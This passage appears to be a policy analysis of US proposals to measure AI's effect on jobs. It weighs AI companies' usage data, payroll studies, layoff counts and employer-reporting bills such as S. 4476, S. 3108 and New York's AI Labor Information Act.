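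OpenAI's age tables also run in the opposite direction from the bill's. They give the share of each topic's messages that comes from each age group, whereas the bill asks what share of each age group's use goes to each task. A researcher can convert one into the other:

share of the group's messages on a task = (group's share of that task's messages × task's share of all messages) / group's share of all messages

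Suppose young adults send 40% of writing messages, writing makes up 20% of all messages, and young adults send 32% of all messages. Writing then makes up 0.40 × 0.20 / 0.32, or 25%, of young adults' ChatGPT messages. This is only approximate if the overall share for writing includes people who didn't give their age, since they may use ChatGPT differently.

Signals has monthly figures going back to July 2024, and Anthropic moved to monthly figures in June 2026. Both publish sooner than the bill would let them report. OpenAI released its September 2026 data on 26 October, but under the bill's 91-day rule it couldn't have submitted figures for all of September before 30 December. Anthropic published its February sample after 40 days.

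Some company research fits none of the four categories. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) studied their own employer. They found that junior positions made up a smaller share of technical hiring as staff used more AI agents. By August, the agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. One AI company is hardly typical of the economy, and the study doesn't show that agents caused the change in hiring. But it measures AI use and hiring together, which the bill's data would not. The study couldn't go into the federal database, because its statistics identify an employer.

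### Access for outside researchers

Anyone can download the main datasets. *OpenAI Signals v3.0* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) allows reuse of its data for any purpose, with credit to the source. Anthropic also publishes its Economic Index data, and an independent software package, *aieconindex*, makes the data easier to analyse. But the datasets cover only the questions that the companies chose to ask.

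In *Grounding AI Policy* (2024), the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, urged AI companies to let users donate their data to researchers, include information about use in transparency reports, and try sharing data directly with researchers on a larger scale.

In spring 2026, Anthropic tried sharing data on Claude use directly with outside researchers. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes how groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each designed a study of roughly 250,000 conversations. The groups wrote questions for Claude to answer about each conversation and received only the combined results. The Stanford group found that in over half of conversations, people gave Claude tasks that affect others or are hard to undo. In nearly three-quarters, the person set the direction and Claude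 assisted.

The researchers were free to publish results that embarrassed Anthropic. The company chose the three groups and kept the right to review the researchers' work for privacy, misuse, confidential information and accuracy. The right to review accuracy could give it a lot of influence in a dispute, since only Anthropic holds the conversations.

The pilot showed that Claude's answers depend on how a researcher words a question, and mistakes are hard to find because nobody is allowed to read the conversations. The groups tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, but some questions that worked there produced misleading categories with Claude's real users. BLS would face the same difficulty with every company that used AI to sort its data. If each company classified the same small, public set of test conversations before submitting its data, BLS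 could at least see whether two companies sorted the same request differently. As the WildChat tests showed, those conversations would need to resemble ordinary work.

Anthropic found the pilot slow and expensive and has not decided whether it can expand it. In 2025 the company also offered researchers grants of $10,000 to $50,000 for economic studies (SiliconANGLE, 2025), and in June 2026 it committed $200 million to a research fund, according to AI Brief's *Anthropic commits $200M to study AI's economic impact* (2026). Grants can pay for surveys and analysis, but they don't by themselves give anyone access to usage records.

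### What a federal database would add, and what it could lose

The greatest benefit of a federal database would be common categories. Comparing Anthropic's 35% with OpenAI's 6.7% doesn't currently show whether coding is more common on Claude than on ChatGPT, because Anthropic's figure covers all Claude.ai conversations that match computer and mathematical occupations, while OpenAI's covers one group of activities within US work requests. If both companies used the same definitions and units, the remaining difference would reflect their customers. The bill's sponsors say in their one-page U.S. Senate summary that it can help create "shared, universal datasets". Shared datasets are realistic, but they are unlikely to be universal because companies may decline to take part.

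Continuity is a weaker argument for the bill. Companies change their methods, as Anthropic did in June when it introduced daily samples and a new way to classify output, and they could stop publishing if their priorities change. BLS has long experience keeping a series consistent and explaining breaks in it, but its series would last only as long as companies kept sending data.

BLS would also be a more neutral publisher than AI companies, which sell the products they study and choose which results to emphasise. Anthropic, for example, highlighted a survey finding that the people who delegate most to Claude are the most optimistic about their work. The survey reached only Claude users, and about 30% of respondents worked in computing or mathematics. Anthropic disclosed these limits, but BLS would have less reason to lead with a hopeful result. BLS's figures would still depend on the companies'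 own counts.

The main loss would be company names, because the bill bans attribution. Differences between products would also disappear. Anthropic rates how much Claude decides for itself on a scale from 1 to 5, and Claude Code scores 0.37 points higher than chat and Cowork. About two-thirds of that gap exists because people delegate more to Claude Code on the same tasks. A table broken down only by task would not show the change from chatbots to agents, which may matter more for jobs than the mix of tasks.

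Companies could avoid these losses by continuing to publish their own reports, but some might treat a federal submission as a substitute and stop. Researchers would then have more comparable data and know less about each product, so the Labor Department should encourage companies to keep publishing.

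## What data on AI use can show about jobs

A count of AI interactions does not directly measure the number of jobs, and an increase in AI use can lead to more jobs, fewer jobs or no change.

### From time saved to jobs

Suppose AI lets an accountant reconcile a client's books in one hour instead of two. If the accountant spends the saved hour checking the AI's work, output stays the same. If she spends it on another client, output per worker rises and each reconciliation costs the firm less. The firm can then lower its prices or keep the savings as profit. Lower prices may attract new clients, who bring more work. The firm may also reorganise, for example by having senior staff review the AI's work and giving trainees less to do. Hiring and pay usually change last, and a firm that needs fewer people will often leave vacancies unfilled before it dismisses anyone.

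Usage data don't record what happens after a worker's conversation with a chatbot. Suppose a market research firm has ten analysts, each of whom can write eight reports a month without AI or 24 with it. The firm sells 120 reports a month and uses AI for half of them. If it starts using AI for the other 60 too, it will need only five analysts to write all 120. It could have the other five write a new kind of report that requires visits to shops, where AI is no help, or it could dismiss them.

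| | Before | Firm keeps ten analysts | Firm keeps five analysts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted reports per month | 60 | 120 | 120 |
| Other reports per month | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| Total reports sold | 120 | 160 | 120 |
| AI interactions, at five per assisted report | 300 | 600 | 600 |

AI-assisted reports double, and the chatbot company records the same 600 interactions, whether the firm grows by a third or dismisses half its analysts. The federal database would show the same increase in either case.

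Which outcome is more likely depends largely on demand. Suppose AI multiplies every analyst's output by a, analysts' pay is the only cost, and competition forces firms to pass the whole saving on to customers. Let η be the elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly sales respond to price. Then

new employment / old employment = a^(η − 1)

If AI doubles output per analyst, the price of their work halves. With a price elasticity of demand of 0.5, the industry then needs about seven analysts for every ten it had before. With an elasticity of 1 it still needs ten, and with 1.5 it needs about 14. AI companies' logs contain no information about this elasticity, so researchers would have to estimate it from prices and sales.

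Employment can also change before AI use does, since firms may adjust their hiring plans before they deploy AI, as Revelio Labs' *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026) notes. For example, a bank that expects AI to process loan applications next year might hire no trainees this year. The data would show AI use rising only after hiring had fallen, so a reader who looked for job losses after the rise might conclude that AI had no effect.

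### Who would be missing from the data

The data would not cover all AI use. Some providers may decline to take part, the bill excludes many in-house systems, and some customers' contracts forbid disclosure. People can also download some models and run them on their own computers, so no provider has a record to submit.

These gaps are unlikely to be random. A bank that has automated much of its loan processing is more likely to have built its own tools or negotiated a strict contract than a freelancer with a monthly subscription. The missing use could therefore affect jobs more than the recorded use.

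Let c be the fraction of all AI use that the data cover, p the share of covered use that goes to a task, and m that task's share of the missing use. The error in the published share is then

p − true share = (1 − c)(p − m)

In the earlier example, Larkspur could report only 60% of its interactions. Coding made up 10% of those and 35% of the rest, so the true share was 20%, 10 points higher than the reported share. Someone who knew only the coverage and the reported share could conclude only that the true share was between 6% and 46%. Collecting billions more interactions from the same customers would not narrow that range.

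Membership can also change. Suppose two companies take part in the first quarter and a third joins in the second:

| | First quarter | Second quarter | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two existing participants | 400 million | 380 million | −5% |
| New participant | 130 million, unreported | 120 million | −8% |
| Published total | 400 million | 500 million | +25% |
| Actual total | 530 million | 500 million | −6% |

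The published total rises by a quarter, although use falls at all three companies. BLS could correct this with the two years of older data that a company may include in its first submission. But if BLS revised the first-quarter total from 400 million to 530 million, anyone who knew which company had joined could work out its volume by subtraction. Publishing the 5% fall for existing participants beside both totals would also reveal the newcomer's volume, because readers could subtract 380 million (95% of 400 million) from the second total. BLS would have to round its figures heavily, publish only growth rates, or wait until several companies had joined.

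### What partial data can still show

Partial data can show that people have started doing a task, even though measuring how common it is requires good coverage. If three providers found that requests to negotiate with suppliers' AI agents had risen from almost nothing to 2% of their interactions in a year, that would be useful to anyone who trains purchasing staff, even if the share at other providers were very different. A rise at the same providers over several quarters would also be good evidence of a trend among their customers.

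The data will show new tasks only if the categories have room for them. With a fixed list, the negotiations would probably be counted as "analysis" or "other", so BLS would benefit from asking companies to describe the fastest-growing requests in their "other" category.

Economists have already used one company's partial data in this way, in a study of young workers' employment.

### Young workers in payroll records

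*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) provides the best-known evidence that AI may be affecting jobs. It uses records from the payroll company ADP. The latest version follows a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with between 3.5 million and 5 million full-time employees in any month. It divides occupations into five groups ranked by AI exposure and compares the groups' employment growth since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Erik Brynjolfsson, a Stanford economist, endorses S. 4476.

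Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). In the data available a year earlier, the shortfall was 15%. Older workers had no comparable gap. Across all ages, employment grew by about 6% in the whole sample and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

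The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people into exposed occupations. Young workers left both the most and the least exposed occupations less often than before, and the drop was at least as large in the most exposed.

Brynjolfsson and his co-authors also use Anthropic's Economic Index to test whether the type of AI use matters. They compare occupations by overall use of Claude, the share of that use that automates tasks, and the share that helps people do tasks. For workers aged 22 to 25, a one-standard-deviation increase in the automation measure is associated with employment growth about 10 percentage points lower. The other two measures have no statistically significant relationship with young workers' employment.

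This result supports the bill's approach, because one company's usage data, sorted by occupation, helped economists find a pattern they could not have found from exposure estimates alone. It also shows a weakness, because the bill does not list automation, which was the useful measure. Overall use, which is closer to what the bill would count, was much less informative.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their findings as patterns, not estimates of AI's effect. One reason is that the results change when they account for education. Young workers' employment growth is 17.9 points lower in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI than in the least exposed fifth. Accounting for the share of workers with degrees cuts that difference to 9.1 points. In a broader sample of firms, it falls from 19.3 to 5.9 points, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Education might be a separate cause,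 for example if the pandemic left graduates less well prepared. It might also be part of how AI affects employment, because AI is good at the kind of written knowledge that colleges teach.

Another difficulty is that the trend began before ChatGPT. Exposed occupations grew faster than others early in the pandemic and then lost ground. They have fallen about 30 points relative to other occupations since mid-2020. Roughly 13 of those points reversed the earlier gain, which returned exposed occupations to their pre-pandemic position by November 2022. The other 17 points came after that. This later decline is hard to explain as a return to normal, but it could have a long-term cause other than AI.

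The gap between the most and least exposed occupations is also much smaller in national data. Between 2022 and 2024, it was 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, with a margin of error that includes zero, compared with 13.2 points in the ADP data. The gaps in the two sources are similar for professional services, information and finance (21.3 and 23.1 points) and differ most for education, health and public administration. Recent changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey may explain part of that discrepancy.

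The 19% figure therefore describes the ADP sample well, but it does not establish the national effect of AI. On whether AI is the cause, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026) says the researchers "cannot yet answer that question definitively".

Other researchers have reached different conclusions. Lambert and Schindler studied job postings and online professional profiles and found that remote work accounted for much of the apparent link between AI and weak hiring of junior staff. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors applied nearly the same method to payroll records and still found a link with AI. Frank and colleagues found that jobs exposed to AI had begun to deteriorate before ChatGPT. In a Census Bureau working paper, Tucker found a pattern by age and industry in government records that broadly matches the ADP results.

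### Why total employment shows so little change

Researchers at the Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, and the Brookings Institution looked for disruption across the whole labour market. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* explains that they measured how the share of workers in each occupation changed over the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. If AI were automating jobs on a large scale, the share of workers in vulnerable occupations should have fallen, but the researchers found broad stability.

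*Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025), as reproduced by beSpacific, found that the mix of jobs was changing somewhat faster than in the past, but that the acceleration began before AI was widely used. It found no apparent relationship between measures of exposure, automation and augmentation and either employment or unemployment. Axios' *The jobs crisis is bigger than AI* (2025) attributed weak hiring more to economic conditions and government actions than to automation. Rogelberg's *If AI is roiling the job market, the data isn't showing it* (2026) reported that the Budget Lab reached a similar conclusion in an early 2026 update. People from highly exposed occupations were not staying unemployed for longer than before, according to Briefly's *If AI is roiling the job market the data isnt showing it*.

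The Yale and ADP results can be reconciled because the young workers in the most exposed groups hold a small share of all jobs. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the ADP sample, and about 57% of them were in the two most exposed groups in November 2022. An 11% fall in employment among those exposed young workers is at most about 0.6% of all jobs in the sample (0.10 × 0.57 × 0.11). A measure of the whole occupational mix could easily miss a change that small, especially if older workers' employment in the same occupations was growing.

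By late 2026 there was more evidence of a small overall effect. Economists at the bank Goldman Sachs had estimated by June that AI was reducing employment in affected industries by a net 11,000 jobs a month (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). Over a year that comes to 132,000 jobs, or about 0.08% of US employment. The official payroll survey could not detect a monthly loss of 11,000 jobs, because its margin of error for a single month is more than 100,000.

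In their December update, Goldman's Sarah Dong and Joseph Briggs also found that sectors with more AI use had weaker payroll growth outside manufacturing and higher unemployment. The relationship is statistically significant, but it does not show whether AI use caused either result. Companies in a sector with falling sales may adopt AI to save money and cut jobs for the same reason.

AI has also created work. Dong and Briggs estimate that employment in the kinds of construction most exposed to data centres has risen by 319,000 since 2022, relative to the trend in construction generally. These jobs last only as long as the building work, and they do little to help a young programmer who can't find a first job. AI usage data would miss them, because a chatbot company's logs only record people using the chatbot.

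### What layoff counts measure

The most widely quoted figures come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a company that helps laid-off workers find new jobs. Employers cited AI for 142,393 announced job cuts in the first 11 months of 2026, or 21% of all cuts, according to *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026). They cited it for 54,694 in the same months of 2025.

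The number of announced job cuts attributed to AI has clearly risen, but their share of all cuts overstates the change because the total fell. Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, puts all announced cuts through November at 692,510, down 41% from 1,170,821 a year earlier. Much of that fall came from government, where cuts dropped by 92%. AI's share would have risen from 4.7% to about 12% if the total had stayed at its 2025 level.

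The monthly figures also vary far more than AI use does. Employers attributed 38,579 cuts to AI in May and 1,265 in October, although business use of AI did not fall much between those months. *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 中财网, gives 20,992 for November, when consumer goods companies and insurers blamed AI as well as technology companies. A few large companies' announcements can determine a month's total.

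An announcement may also cover job cuts planned over several years. In November, the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble said it planned to cut its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. The Challenger report does not separate immediate layoffs from later ones, as CME Group (2026) warns, so a month's count is not the number of people who lost their jobs that month.

When an employer gives AI as the reason for job cuts, this shows that it planned to cut jobs and chose to name AI publicly, but not that AI now does the work or that the jobs would otherwise have survived. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) also distinguishes a stated reason from an independent measure of cause. It quotes Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour market analytics firm Lightcast, who says the data do not show AI replacing workers en masse.

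Employers may have reasons to overstate AI's role in job cuts, which critics call "AI-washing". Investors may prefer to hear that a company is automating than that it hired too many people or is losing customers. A company may also cut jobs to pay for AI, even if AI can't yet do the work. Andy Challenger, the outplacement firm's chief revenue officer, said in April that whether or not individual jobs are being replaced by AI, "the money for those roles is". Layoffs that fund AI spending would pose a different problem for policymakers from layoffs caused by automation.

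Companies can also understate AI's role. Amazon attributed recent layoffs to reducing bureaucracy while it was investing heavily in AI, and outsiders could only guess how much the two were connected. New York asks employers about AI in formal layoff notices, but no notice cited it in the first year. At least some employers seem more willing to cite AI to investors than on a government form.

The count also omits hiring freezes and jobs that employers leave vacant. If Brynjolfsson and his co-authors are right that the adjustment is happening through hiring, layoff counts will miss most of it. Challenger's count also covers only a small part of ordinary job loss. JOLTS typically records more than 1.5 million layoffs and discharges a month, so all the cuts Challenger has counted for 2026 would amount to less than 5% of the national total.

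### The claim of "more than a hundred thousand"

Sen. Mark Warner and Sen. Budd introduced the bill on 30 April 2026. In the announcement from Warner's office, Brendan Steinhauser, chief executive of the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, said more than a hundred thousand Americans had already lost jobs in "AI-driven layoffs". He did not give a source or say what period the figure covered.

The most likely source is Challenger's running total, which starts in 2023, when the firm began tracking AI separately. The total to November 2026 is 214,218. Subtracting the 142,393 for 2026 leaves 71,825 from earlier years. *AI Becomes Top Cause of US Job Cuts in 2026* (IANS, 2026) put the total for January to May at 87,714. Subtracting May's 38,579 leaves 49,135 for the first four months. Adding that to the 71,825 from earlier years gives a running total of 120,960 at the end of April.

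That is more than a hundred thousand, but Challenger had not yet published its April figures on the day of the announcement. The total through March matches the claim only if employers attributed fewer than about 21,000 of April's 83,387 cuts to AI. For 2026 alone, the cuts that employers attributed to AI were still below 50,000 at the end of April and did not pass a hundred thousand until the summer.

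The wording is too strong even if the number is right. Challenger counts jobs that employers said they would cut, not people who had already left, and does not test whether AI was the cause. Goldman's similar count for May 2023 to October 2026 is 208,000, about 15,000 more than Challenger's for roughly the same period. The claim is also somewhat at odds with the sponsors' one-page Senate summary, which describes AI as "primarily changing the nature of jobs rather than directly eliminating jobs".

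The bill would not settle whether AI use affects jobs, since none of the data it lists include layoffs. A better test would link data on AI use to employment records.

### Linking AI use to employment records

Researchers can link two datasets if both describe the same places, occupations, industries, employers or people. More specific links can show more about jobs, but the bill is less likely to allow them.

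| AI usage data by | Employment records to link | Would S. 4476 allow it? |
|---|---|---|
| State or metropolitan area | Local employment and wages | Yes, the bill lists this breakdown |
| Task | Employment in occupations that normally do the task | Yes, if the categories match O*NET |
| User's occupation | Employment and wages by occupation | Not listed, but companies could volunteer it |
| Customer's industry | Payroll and JOLTS figures by industry | Not listed, but companies could volunteer it |
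| Employer | The employer's payroll and wage records | Probably not |
| Individual worker | The worker's employment and earnings | No |

Brynjolfsson and his co-authors compared AI adoption with employment across states. They measured adoption by dividing each state's share of Claude use by the size of its labour force, then sorted the states into four levels. Employment of young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 19% in the states with the highest adoption and fell least in those with the lowest.

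A federal database would improve on this because it could combine data on several companies' customers. But states differ in many ways besides AI use. The same study found a fall of about 21% in the West and 7% in the South, and a downturn in the technology industry might affect the West more regardless of AI use there. Tables by metropolitan area would give researchers more places to compare, including some in the same state.

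Data on AI use can also be linked to jobs by task, much as the payroll study did with Anthropic's data. However, a bookkeeper may ask an AI to do a translator's task. Data on users' occupations would avoid this problem, and OpenAI has shown that a company can produce such data for some accounts. Because the list in the U.S. Senate text is open-ended, BLS could invite companies to report users' occupations without an amendment to the bill, but it could not require them to.

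Companies may find it easier to report industry than occupation, since a provider often knows what kind of business a corporate customer runs. BLS could then, for example, compare AI use in insurance with insurers' hiring and wages. The main obstacle would again be contracts that forbid disclosure.

Unemployment claims are another possible source. California EDD's *AI and the Labor Market* tracks claims by occupation, which researchers could compare with AI use in the state. However, claimants report their own occupations, which the state does not verify, and the state withholds very small counts. Claims would also show little about reduced hiring of graduates, because people who have never had a job generally can't claim unemployment insurance.

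The most informative data would link individual employers' AI use to their payrolls. It could show whether the market research firm kept ten analysts or five. ADP's data can't currently provide this link because the company removes firms' identities before researchers see the records. S. 4476 would not provide it either, since submitted statistics may not identify an employer. If a bank submitted its own figures, however, BLS would know who had sent them and might be able to compare them internally with the bank's answers to the BLS payroll survey. The bill neither authorises this comparison nor explains how it would fit with the ban on identifying employers.

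The government could avoid that uncertainty by linking its own BTOS and LEHD records, and S. 4476 would not prevent it from doing so. BTOS doesn't measure how much each firm uses AI, so the AI companies' data could add detail by industry or region.

Brynjolfsson and his co-authors say the ideal dataset for checking whether the ADP results hold nationally would cover all employment, at frequent intervals, with workers' ages and occupations. Even if researchers could add each firm's AI use, they would still have to account for firms choosing when to adopt AI. If firms employed fewer young people after adopting AI, researchers would need to compare them with similar firms that had the same sales and hiring trends beforehand but did not adopt it.

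## Employer reports and federal surveys as alternatives

Employers have records that AI companies lack, such as records of whom they hired, whom they dismissed and which jobs they left empty after someone quit. Several bills in Congress and the states would collect reports from employers on how AI has changed their staffing. Others would add questions to federal surveys or make better use of records the government already holds. Most of these bills come closer to measuring jobs than S. 4476 does, but many rely on employers to judge what AI caused.

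### Quarterly reports under S. 3108

The *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025), S. 3108, is the most direct attempt. Hawley introduced it with Warner on 5 November 2025, and it went to the same Senate committee that later received S. 4476. Three House members introduced their own version in June 2026, according to Giella, who still listed the bill among pending proposals on 3 December.

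Publicly traded companies and federal agencies would have to send BLS four counts within 30 days of the end of each quarter:

- people laid off because AI replaced or automated their work
- people hired because the employer had brought in AI
- posts left unfilled because AI had taken over the work
- people in retraining because of AI

Each count covers only cases "substantially due" to AI, a phrase the bill does not define. BLS would publish the results within 60 days of the end of the quarter, so a layoff in January 2028 would appear by 30 May. Every other quarter, it would also analyse the net impact on jobs. That analysis would cover only the employers that report, so it would exclude, for example, jobs that AI creates at a private construction firm building a data centre.

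The Labor Department would have 180 days to decide by regulation which private companies must also report. The bill does not cover state and local governments.

Sen. Warner sponsors both S. 3108 and S. 4476, but the bills start from different views of the problem. S. 4476 rests on the finding that AI is mainly changing tasks. In Warner's announcement of S. 3108, Hawley said AI was "already replacing American workers" and cited projections of 10% to 20% unemployment within five years. Nothing in the employment data so far resembles that, but a regular count of AI-related layoffs would matter much more if that changed.

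The count of unfilled posts is the bill's best feature, because so much of the available evidence points to reduced hiring, but the provision is poorly drafted. S. 3108 counts posts "occupied at any point during the prior quarter" that the employer has decided not to fill. Suppose a clerk leaves on 15 May and the company decides in June not to hire a replacement. The post was occupied in the first quarter, so it belongs in the second-quarter report. On a literal reading, it also belongs in the third-quarter report, because it was occupied for half of the second quarter. If the company instead leaves the job open and decides in December not to fill it, no report includes the post, because it was empty throughout the third quarter. BLS could prevent the double count with clear instructions, but the bill's wording would make it harder to include posts that employers take months to abandon. The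 count would also omit jobs that a growing company would have created without AI.

### How many layoffs did AI cause?

Even an honest employer may not know how many of its job cuts were caused by AI. Suppose a company has 100 clerks. Its sales fall by 20%, and in the same year it adopts AI that raises each clerk's output by 25%. It now needs 80 / 1.25 = 64 clerks, so it dismisses 36.

With the fall in sales but without AI, the company would have needed 80 clerks, so AI accounts for 16 of the 36 dismissals, or 44%. If sales had held up, AI alone would have cut the number of clerks from 100 to 80, so by this comparison it accounts for 20 dismissals, or 56%. The lower figure is AI's effect in the usual sense, but to calculate it, the company has to know how many clerks it would have kept without AI.

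The bills would also produce different numbers from the same dismissals. Under S. 3108, the company would report how many people's layoffs were substantially due to AI. It can't identify which 16 clerks AI replaced, so it might report 16, all 36 or none. A New York bill would count people displaced "in full or in part" because of AI, which could include all 36. A national total based on one of these tests could not sensibly be compared with a state total based on another.

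S. 3108 excludes layoffs made only to free up money for AI, since AI has not taken over the work of the people dismissed. This exclusion brings its count closer to measuring automation.

GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, raised a similar doubt in June 2026. *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts* reviewed six bills introduced between 15 March 2025 and 15 March 2026, including S. 3108, and found that their main priorities were better data and support for training. It questioned whether employers or agencies could reliably attribute layoffs to AI or identify the workers likely to lose their jobs. The review does not cover S. 4476, which Warner and Budd introduced more than six weeks after the review period ended. That bill largely avoids the attribution problem, but only because it does not call for data on layoffs.

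GovAI called the bills first steps. It also recommended stronger unemployment insurance and policies that the government can scale up if AI's effects arrive quickly, because late or uncertain data could leave too little time to design them.

### Why employers might report too many or too few

A legal duty to report can get an answer from every large company, but it can't ensure that the answers are accurate. Some employers would still have motives for AI-washing, and others may report zero because they fear bad publicity, a union dispute or new regulation.

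S. 3108 could strengthen those fears. It requires BLS to publish the data behind its reports, and it provides for confidential submission only by companies that are not publicly traded, so a listed company's layoff count could become public. Researchers would gain data on named companies, which S. 4476 forbids, but each company would choose what number to report knowing that employees and reporters might read it.

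Publicity could also discourage some false reports. If a chief executive told investors that AI had eliminated 500 jobs and the company reported none to BLS, someone would probably notice. That check works only for companies that have spoken publicly about AI. S. 3108 has no penalty for false or missing reports.

The bill would also let BLS collect the counts through an existing survey, which would spare companies another form. But JOLTS, the obvious candidate, samples individual workplaces, while the bill applies to whole companies, so BLS would have to change whom it asks. Publishing a named company's underlying data would also conflict with the BLS confidentiality pledge.

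### New York's AI Labor Information Act

New York's legislature has passed the broadest reporting requirement. *An Act to amend the labor law* (New York State Senate, 2026), which its sponsors call the AI Labor Information Act, would cover publicly traded companies that do business in the state and other businesses with more than 50 employees. Each would have to report by 1 March on the previous calendar year.

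The employment section calls for estimates of people displaced or hired, hours cut or added, and previously filled posts left empty because of AI. Data on hours are useful because an employer may cut a part-time worker from 30 hours a week to 15 without a layoff. Businesses would also have to describe why they use AI, how often, under what human oversight and with what sensitive personal data. No other bill discussed here would combine information about AI use and staffing in the same employer report.

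The act does not require the 50 employees to work in New York or limit the estimates to jobs there. A national retailer with one shop in Buffalo could report a thousand displaced workers, most of them in Texas. The state Labor Department is supposed to analyse the results by location, so it would need to ask separately for New York jobs on its form.

The sponsor's memo, reproduced in Smith Moses' *Businesses Must Report AI Hiring*, calls for answers "in as close to real time as possible", which an annual report can't provide. The department would have until 29 June, 120 days after 1 March, to publish its analysis, so a job lost in January might not appear in the results for almost 18 months.

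A business that fails to report could face a penalty of up to $500 a day, though it would have 90 days after notice to fix the problem. The penalty provision covers failure to report but does not mention inaccurate estimates, so the easiest way to comply may be to report zero for every estimate.

State senator George Borrello, a Republican, opposed the bill partly because of the difficulty of attributing effects to AI. The Post-Journal (2026) reported that he asked whether using ChatGPT for an advertisement instead of hiring a marketer would count. Under the bill's text it probably wouldn't, unless the business had previously employed someone in that job. He preferred a survey by the state Labor Department. A survey would be cheaper for businesses and could cover only a sample of them, but the businesses that answered would still have to decide what AI had caused.

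Supporters argue that the state should not wait for certainty. At an August rally, the sponsors and several unions said recurring data would show where to direct retraining (*Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act*, New York State Senate, 2026). The data could help with that even if the totals were unreliable. For example, if insurers across Rochester reported that they had stopped replacing clerks, a training agency would have reason to contact them.

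Governor Kathy Hochul doesn't appear to have signed or vetoed the bill by late November 2026, when Smith Moses still listed the Assembly version as passed by the Senate, with no decision from the governor. That month she vetoed a different AI bill, which would have required warnings that chatbots' answers may be wrong. Campbell (2026), in *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*, reported that she thought it too broad and a possible violation of free speech. Those objections have little bearing on a staffing report. Workplace Privacy Report (2026) had discussed the two bills together in June, so readers could easily mistake the veto of one for the defeat of the other.

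If Hochul signs, the first reports would be due on 1 March 2027 and would cover a year when few businesses had been keeping such records. Thompson Coburn's *New York Legislature Passes AI Workforce Impact Disclosure Bill* (2026) suggests that the governor might negotiate a later date. New York governors often sign a bill in return for a promise that lawmakers will amend it the next year. Clark's *Full list* (2026) reports that Hochul made at least five such deals in the batch of 61 bills she finished on 23 November.

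### AI questions in layoff notices

States have the simpler option of adding a question to the notices that employers must already file before mass layoffs. The federal Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act and similar state laws require these notices.

New York tried employer reporting first. Since March 2025, the state has asked employers on its layoff notice form whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs, and an employer that ticks the box must name the technology. More than 160 companies filed notices in roughly the first year, and none attributed its layoffs to AI or automation, according to the National Law Review.

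That result is unlikely to be chance. If 5% of companies with mass layoffs had been willing to tick the box, the probability that all 160 would leave it blank is 0.95¹⁶⁰, or about 1 in 3,700. At 2%, the probability is still only about 4%. Either AI contributed to very few of these layoffs, or employers that knew it had contributed did not report it, and the form can't show which. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer quoted by Giella, blamed the lack of clear guidance on what counts and whether an answer is mandatory.

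Connecticut requires a similar disclosure by law. Since 1 October 2026, employers filing WARN notices there must say whether the layoffs are "related to the employer's use of artificial intelligence" or other technology, as Paul Hastings explains. "Related to" is a loose test, but it may make it harder for an employer to justify answering no.

California followed with *Senate Bill No. 951* (California Legislature, 2026), which Governor Gavin Newsom approved on 30 September. From July 2027, employers must disclose in their notices whether AI is responsible for a mass layoff, relocation or site closure. The state's Employment Development Department will publish a quarterly summary and study AI's impact on hiring and the workplace. New York's checkbox had no comparable publication, so California should produce a more useful data series if employers answer.

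The notices have high thresholds. In California, the duty to give notice generally applies to employers with at least 75 employees and to layoffs of at least 50, according to Reuters (2026), which also warned that AI's effects may appear as reduced hiring rather than layoffs. An earlier version of the California bill would have required employers to notify the state when they permanently stopped hiring for an occupation because of AI, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. Giella's account of the signed law mentions only layoffs, relocations and closures.

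The *AI Workforce PREPARE Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025), S. 3339, would add a federal reporting requirement. Republican Jim Banks introduced it in December 2025, and it has co-sponsors from both parties. If AI was a "substantial factor" in a mass layoff, the employer would have to describe the AI, estimate the percentage of job losses attributable to it and list any retraining it had offered. The company with 100 clerks would write 44% or 56%, whereas New York's form has only a box to tick. A good-faith estimate would be enough, and the Labor Department would issue guidance on how to make one.

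The new AI statement would apply only to mass layoffs, which the WARN Act treats as separate from plant closings. A company that shut a call centre and gave all its work to AI would still have to file a notice, but apparently without the AI statement. The notices go to state and local officials and to the affected workers or their unions, not to a national collection. S. 3339 would not create one, so researchers would have to gather the notices state by state.

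### More detailed federal surveys

A confidential survey reduces an employer's incentive to distort its answers, because nobody outside the statistical agency sees them. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Authorization and Transparency Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), S. 4742, takes this approach. Mark Kelly, Jim Banks and Todd Young, who had signed the March letter to the statistical agencies, introduced the bill on 10 June 2026. It went to the same Senate committee as S. 3108 and S. 4476.

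The AI DATA Act would require a monthly employer survey of job openings, hires and separations by industry, occupation and area. The federal Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey (JOLTS) already collects most of this, but not occupation. Adding occupation would show, for example, whether employers were hiring fewer bookkeepers, without requiring them to explain why.

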